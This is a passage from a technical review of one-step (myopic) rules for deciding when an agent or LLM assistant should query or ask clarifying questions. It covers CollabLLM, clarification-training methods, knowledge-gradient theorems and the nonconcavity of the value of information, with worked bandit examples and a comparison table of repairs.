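*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating the conversation that follows and averaging the final reward, which combines task success, engagement and a penalty for length. A setting, w, limits how many later exchanges the simulation includes. Only the immediate reply counts when w = 0, while w = 1 lets the user answer and the model reply once, as in a one-step rule. Larger values leave room for follow-up questions.

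In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guessed the details and got them wrong, while another asked about them. Both replies scored zero for immediate task success. The question scored much higher in the simulated conversations, especially with w = 2 or 3. Wu and colleagues found that w = 2 balanced performance and computation well.

CollabLLM fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. One version solved 16.5% of difficult math problems in simulated conversations, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% when that model was told to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

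On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked more needless questions, answering only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

A longer simulation includes later questions only if the simulated assistant asks them. In the flight example, suppose the assistant asks the second question with probability p after a yes to the first. The first question is then worth 45.5p − 5 dollars, which is positive only if p is above 11%. If the model rarely follows up, training discourages the first question, and the model gets fewer chances to learn to ask the second. BAMCP stopped querying for a similar reason.

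Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, reward an assistant for the whole conversation. They hide 1 to 15 details from an image description, and the assistant questions a simulated user to recover them. The reward is the fraction of hidden details that appear in the final description. The gains from successive questions add up to the total improvement, so two questions that help only together share the credit for their joint result.

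With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share of details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained models recovered about the same share, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than better guessing. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a target image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

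Each detail counts separately in this reward, as in ADAPT, so the experiment doesn't test questions whose answers are useful only in combination. It does show that learning what to ask is different from learning when to stop. The number of questions was fixed during training, and when the trained models could choose when to stop, they asked up to 4.8 fewer questions on average and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. They stopped early even though the reward included no penalty for asking.

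CIGAsk, the method in Li, Wu and Meng's *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), adds a separate credit for each question, based on how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. A second term rewards the model for asking at least once when a request is ambiguous and penalizes it for asking when the request is clear.

When trained only on examples, a 7-billion-parameter model never asked for clarification on a financial question-answering test and had an F1 score of 0.581. With CIGAsk, it scored 0.795 and asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Without the second term, it asked about far fewer of the ambiguous questions.

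This credit can reward the first question in the flight example because the reply tells the assistant more about which ticket is right, even though it doesn't yet change the booking. The average credit is about 0.27 before weighting. However, like the EC² score, the credit doesn't depend on how much money is at stake, so the assistant can't compare it with the $5 fee.

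## What the cases share and when the one-step rule is right

When an agent's rewards stay fixed, the one-step rule usually errs by skipping queries that the best plan would make. Two theorems from Hay and colleagues explain this pattern and show when the rule's decision is correct. Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.

### When a positive one-step value is enough

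Whenever the one-step rule calls for an observation, so does the best policy, because the best plan is worth at least as much as observing once and then stopping. Hay and colleagues prove this for an agent that gives up some reward for each observation, then stops and takes one option.

The two policies may still choose different observations. In the earlier example with three options and a known option worth 0.6, the one-step rule observes option 1 first, while the best policy observes option 2.

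The proof requires that declining to observe means stopping for good. If the agent can decline now and ask later, declining may be worth more than stopping, so a positive one-step value no longer shows that the agent should ask now. The rule can therefore make the agent ask too early when asking next week would be cheaper.

The theorem still holds in a fixed bandit, where the best strategy makes all its queries first, so declining one query means making no more. It can fail if the rewards drift, the query fee changes or the agent may never need the answer.

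### When a one-step value of zero is enough

The one-step rule gives weaker evidence when it favors stopping than when it favors querying. Hay and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal if the rule favors stopping now and in every state of knowledge the agent could reach by observing more.

To see why, take any plan with a limited number of observations and consider the last one. The agent stops after it, so the observation is worth exactly its one-step value, which doesn't exceed its cost, and the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The observation before it is now the last, so the agent can drop that one too, and so on until none remain. The same argument covers plans without a fixed limit. Endless observation would cost more than any decision is worth, so cutting such a plan off after a very large number of observations barely changes its value.

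With the known arm at 0.7 and a fee of 5, the rule recommends against the first query. After one success, however, it would recommend another query, with a net gain of 28.2 units, so the theorem doesn't apply. Declining the first query is a mistake in this case.

The theorem's condition is stricter than it needs to be. After one failure, the best policy is to return to the known arm for good. But if the agent kept querying and saw three successes in a row, the one-step rule would favor another query, with a net gain of 4.4 units. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that stopping after the failure is right.

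Hay and colleagues also prove that, for a given belief about the other options, observing is worthwhile exactly when the known option's value lies in a single interval. Unless it is empty, this interval contains the highest current estimate among the other options. Once the known option leads, raising its value raises the value of stopping by the same amount, but raises the value of observing by no more than that, because the agent might choose another option.

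In the example with 1,000 rounds and a fee of 5, the one-step rule queries the unknown arm only if the known arm yields between about 0.343 and 0.656. The true interval is much wider:

- **Known arm at 0.78.** Querying until the first failure or five straight successes nets about 1.0 unit.
- **Known arm at 0.22.** Querying until the first success or five straight failures nets about 1.4 units.

Because the worthwhile values form an interval, the best policy also queries at every value between 0.22 and 0.78.

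### Choosing what to observe

The one-step rule has stronger guarantees when the agent has a fixed number of free observations and only has to choose what to observe. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) lists three for this rule, called the knowledge gradient, when rewards are normally distributed and the agent makes a single final choice. The rule is optimal by definition when one observation is left, and it finds the best alternative as the number of observations grows without limit. With only two alternatives, it is optimal for any number of observations.

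The result for unlimited observations depends on the noise. With normal noise, an uncertain arm always has a knowledge gradient above zero, so an agent that keeps observing eventually returns to a neglected arm. With yes-or-no rewards, every available observation can have a one-step value of exactly zero, so the rule has no basis for choosing. A fee also removes the guarantee, because the agent may never make a first query, as in the example with noise of 5 and 5,000 rounds.

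A rule that eventually finds the best arm may still find it slowly. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) shows that the knowledge gradient is not asymptotically optimal for identifying the best arm, because it divides its observations among the arms in the wrong proportions. The paper's replacement also looks only one step ahead, but it chooses the observation that most increases the probability of selecting the best arm, rather than the one that most increases the expected reward of the selected arm.

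For a limited number of observations, N, Wang and Powell prove that the knowledge gradient achieves at least

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ

of the best possible value, provided that the value of information is submodular, meaning that returns always diminish. If they do, each step closes at least 1/N of the remaining gap to the best plan. The guarantee is 75% for two observations and 65% for ten, and it approaches 63% as N grows.

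This result uses an unusual measure of a policy's value. Wang and Powell value each way the policy might divide its observations among the arms as if the agent had fixed that division in advance, then average these values, weighting each by how often the policy produces that division. A policy therefore gets no credit for choosing its observations in response to earlier results.

A guarantee for ordinary expected value would need a stronger condition, that no possible result makes a later observation more valuable. Wang and Powell prove that this condition fails for every independent normal belief with noisy observations. It also fails with yes-or-no rewards. For example, with the known arm at 0.7, a first success raises the one-step value of the next query from 0 to 0.033 per round.

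Even the weaker condition often fails at the beginning. Wang and Powell show that, for two arms, it holds if the starting estimates are equal. If they differ, observing one arm can increase the value of observing the other until the agent has enough data. For example, suppose the estimates differ by 0.5, and each arm has a belief with a standard deviation of 1 and noise of 5. The effect then lasts until the agent has observed each arm about four times.

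A percentage guarantee also means little once observations carry fees. Suppose the best plan brings in 100 units and costs 70 in fees, for a net gain of 30. A plan that brings in 63 units for the same fees loses 7. In their experiments, Wang and Powell found no policy that was best on every problem, and concluded that theoretical guarantees alone are not a reliable way to choose a policy.

### When sources stop complementing one another

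Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, study an agent that makes a fixed number of observations per period from several sources. Each source measures, with normal noise, some mixture of the quantity of interest and other unknowns, such as biases. Liang and colleagues assume that the agent can't learn the quantity exactly unless it uses every source, which rules out the learning traps described earlier.

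They prove that choosing the observations that are best for the current period is optimal in three situations:

- **Separable sources.** Observing one source makes it less valuable relative to the others but doesn't change how the others compare. The one-step choice is then optimal from the start. An example is a source that measures the quantity plus several independent biases, alongside sources that each measure one of the biases.
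- **Large batches.** If the agent makes enough observations per period, the one-step choice of a whole batch is optimal from the start.
- **Late periods.** For almost all other combinations of sources, the best policy follows the one-step choice after a finite number of periods.

Separability explains why removing a source can help. In the three-source learning trap, removing the direct measurement of ω leaves two separable sources, so even agents who look only one step ahead choose between them optimally.

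When the sources contribute equally to the quantity of interest, Liang and colleagues show that a batch of 8(R + 1)K^1.5 observations is large enough. K is the number of sources, and R is large if the agent's starting beliefs are precise or strongly correlated. This batch can be far larger than needed. For three independent sources with R = 1, the formula gives 84 observations, but a batch of one is enough because the sources are separable.

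The one-step choice fails early on because two sources can be more useful together than either is alone. In one of the paper's examples, after four observations the best single addition is source 1, but the best pair to add is sources 2 and 3. As data accumulate, the agent's remaining uncertainties about what the different sources measure become nearly independent, and this complementarity fades. Precise beliefs alone don't make it fade. It takes longer to fade if the agent starts with more precise beliefs, because each observation then changes those beliefs less.

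These results hold for any payoff, including one with a cost per period and a free choice of when to stop. They determine what the agent should observe but not how long it should continue, so an agent can be right to choose its sources one step at a time and still need to plan further ahead to decide whether another period is worth the cost.

### Does the first bit of information have to be worthless?

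The near-zero value of a first query could be a general property of information or a result of what queries happen to reveal. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) gives the basic reason to suspect a general property, which is that unless an agent starts out indifferent between its options, a weak signal won't change its choice, whatever the signal shows.

The same paper finds that expecting free information later can lead an agent to acquire more now. In the two-step route, for example, if the agent knew it would learn the second step's reward for free after the first episode, querying the first step would be worth about 100 units instead of zero.

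Radner and Stiglitz turned the intuition about weak signals into a theorem in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it for a finite number of possible states and signals. The premises are as follows:

1. The amount of information, θ, can take any value from zero upward. At zero, the signals have the same probabilities in every state, so they reveal nothing.
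2. As θ rises from zero, the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly.
3. The agent's best action also changes continuously as θ rises from zero, and at zero it is the same action, a₀, whatever the signal.

A small change in θ then has no first-order effect through the agent's choice of action, because a₀ was already the best choice. Any first-order effect must come from the signal probabilities, which gives

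V′(0) = Σₛ P(s) u(a₀, s) × Σᵧ q′(y | s, 0)

where V′(0) is the marginal value of information at zero, P(s) is the starting probability of state s, u(a₀, s) is the payoff from a₀ in that state, and q′ is the rate at which the probability of signal y changes. In each state, the signal probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The whole expression is therefore 0.

If information is worth anything, its value must start flat and then rise as the amount of information grows, so returns increase over some range. Chade and Schlee note that an agent paying a constant price per unit will therefore never buy a small amount. As the price falls, the agent goes from buying nothing to buying a substantial amount. They also prove that measuring information in different units can't remove the problem.

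The theorem fails if the agent starts out indifferent. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, the agent chooses the size of a bet and is equally likely to win or lose that amount. Every bet has the same expected payoff, so even a faint signal makes one bet better than the rest, and the first unit of information has positive value. Similarly, when two arms in the earlier examples start with equal estimates, returns diminish from the first query.

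The theorem also fails when a small amount of information means a small chance of conclusive evidence. Suppose a signal occurs with probability θ in one state and never in the other. However small θ is, an agent that sees the signal knows the state and may change its action completely, which violates the third premise.

Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, where it needs a stronger form of smoothness. They illustrate this with a signal spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one state and between θ and 1 + θ in the other. The probability of any given range of signals changes smoothly with θ, but a signal outside the overlap reveals the state, and the chance of that rises in proportion to θ. The first bit of information is therefore valuable, and returns never increase.

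Even when the theorem holds, it applies to arbitrarily small amounts of information, while a query provides a fixed amount. As the earlier examples with noise of 1 and 5 showed, one query may provide enough information to be valuable.

Returns can also increase when the first observation has value. Chade and Schlee construct a problem with normal noise in which every observation is worth more than the one before. The agent picks a number a ≥ 0 and earns 2a in one state and 2a − a² in the other. If the states are equally likely, one observation is worth 0.86 and a second adds 2.34. Returns can keep growing because there is no limit to what the agent can earn in the first state. An agent choosing among a few arms can gain no more than the value of perfect information, so returns must eventually diminish. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) gives other conditions under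 which information can have increasing returns at every scale.

### What changes if the agent can choose its signal

Whitmeyer argues that, for a given amount of information, the result depends on which signal the agent receives. Whitmeyer measures the amount by the expected change in the agent's beliefs, for example the average reduction in entropy. Some signals can be much more useful than others that change beliefs by the same average amount.

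If the agent can choose the most useful signal for each amount of information, the first bit has positive value in any nontrivial decision, and marginal returns never increase. The proof relies on mixing signals. Suppose the agent flips a coin to choose between a weak signal and a strong one. Under Whitmeyer's measure, the mixture contains no more information than the average of the two signals, and its value is the average of their values. The best signal with that average amount of information must be at least as good as the mixture, so the curve of value against amount can't bend upward.

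If the agent instead receives the least useful signal of each amount, small amounts of information are worth exactly zero for almost any starting belief, provided the numbers of states and useful actions are finite.

In the yes-or-no example with the known arm at 0.7, suppose a query has a 1-in-50 chance of revealing the unknown arm's true success rate and otherwise shows nothing. Perfect information is worth 45 units over 1,000 rounds, so this query is worth 45/50 = 0.9 units. An ordinary query, which shows a single success or failure, is worth 0.

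The ordinary query is worthless because it always moves the estimate by 1/6, which is never enough to change the agent's choice. The query that rarely reveals the answer usually leaves the estimate unchanged, but when it does reveal the answer, the choice can change. Yet the ordinary query gives more information on average, removing a third of the variance in the agent's belief about the success rate, while the other query removes only 2%.

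The one-step rule is also exactly right about the query that rarely reveals the answer, because each query either reveals the rate, leaving nothing more to learn, or shows nothing and leaves the belief unchanged. The test pull gives up 0.2, so the query is worthwhile at any fee below about 0.7.

An active reinforcement learner usually can't choose its signal in this way, because a query shows whatever reward the last action produced. A language-model assistant has more freedom and can, for example, combine two questions about a flight into one.

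### Comparing one repetition with two

A quick way to detect an S-curve is to check whether the value of information more than doubles between one repetition of an experiment and two. Reyes and Powell also compare the knowledge gradient for one and two repetitions, but they write that an increase indicates an S-curve. An increase is not enough, because Wang and Powell prove that additional observations never reduce the value of information, and the value usually rises even when returns diminish. In the first two-arm example, it rises from 0.04 to 0.056 without an S-curve.

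In that form, the check correctly flags the known arm at 0.7, where the value rises from 0 to 0.0167. It also flags the example with noise of 5.

The check misses problems where it takes three or more results to change the agent's choice. Suppose the known arm yields 0.76. One success raises the unknown arm's estimate to 2/3, and two raise it to 3/4. Both are below 0.76, so one or two queries have a value of 0 and the check finds no S-curve. Three successes raise the estimate to 0.8, which is above 0.76. At a fee of 5, an agent that queries until the first failure or until five straight successes gains about 4.4 units on average.

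For an untried yes-or-no arm with every success rate equally likely, the agent can calculate how far it needs to look. After k straight successes the estimate is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which exceeds a known arm's reward λ only if

k > (2λ − 1)/(1 − λ)

This gives two successes for λ = 0.7, three for 0.76 and nine for 0.9. Any block with fewer queries than that has zero value.

On the two-step route, no number of repetitions is enough. Comparing the one-step value with the value of perfect information reveals both problems. The one-step value is 0 in both, while perfect information is worth about 29 units with the known arm at 0.76 and about 100 on the route. A large difference shows that the one-step value alone can't rule out a query, though it doesn't prove that the query is worthwhile.

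### Which repair works in which case

The table compares three repairs to the one-step rule. "Sets of queries" means valuing fixed combinations of observations, which may differ from one another, then making one observation and recalculating. Solving the full Bellman equation would correct every error in the table, provided the agent's model includes any drift, fee changes and side effects.

| Case | Cause of the error | What the agent does wrong | KG(\*) | Blinkered policy | Sets of queries |
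|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm at 0.7 | One result can't change the choice | Never queries | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Known arm at 0.6 | After some results, one more can't change the choice | Stops too soon | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Noise of 5, gap of 0.5 | One result is too weak | Never queries or stops too soon | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Two-step route, flight booking | Two answers matter only together | Never queries | No | Only if it plans both queries together | Yes |
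| Learning trap | Two sources are useful only together | Keeps using a worse source | No | Doesn't apply | Yes, if the sets are large enough |
| Three options, known one at 0.6 | The first result determines whether a second query is useful | Makes the wrong query first | No | No | No |
| Drifting preferences | The rule ignores that the agent can ask again later | Queries too early and too often | No | No | No |
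| Answer that is cheaper next week | The rule compares asking now only with never asking | Queries too early | No | No | No |
| Surveys that annoy users | The fee leaves out later harm | Queries too often | No | No | No |

KG(\*) and sets of queries only partly correct some errors because they leave out the value of stopping partway through a block. The same omission explains the failure with three options. Observing options 1 and 2 regardless of the first result has a net gain of exactly 0, compared with 0.05 for observing only option 1. An agent that values fixed sets therefore observes option 1 first, as it would under the one-step rule. Observing option 2 first is better only because the agent can skip the second observation when the first result is good.

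None of the three repairs helps an agent that queries too early or too often. Each is designed to count value that the one-step rule misses in a query, so it can only make the agent more willing to query. To avoid querying too early, the agent has to put a value on waiting, as Barilla's method does. If queries also do harm, the agent has to count that harm against their value.

The full Bellman solution accounts for all of this, but a rough approximation to it can do worse than the one-step rule, as BAMCP did on the two-armed test with 30 rounds.
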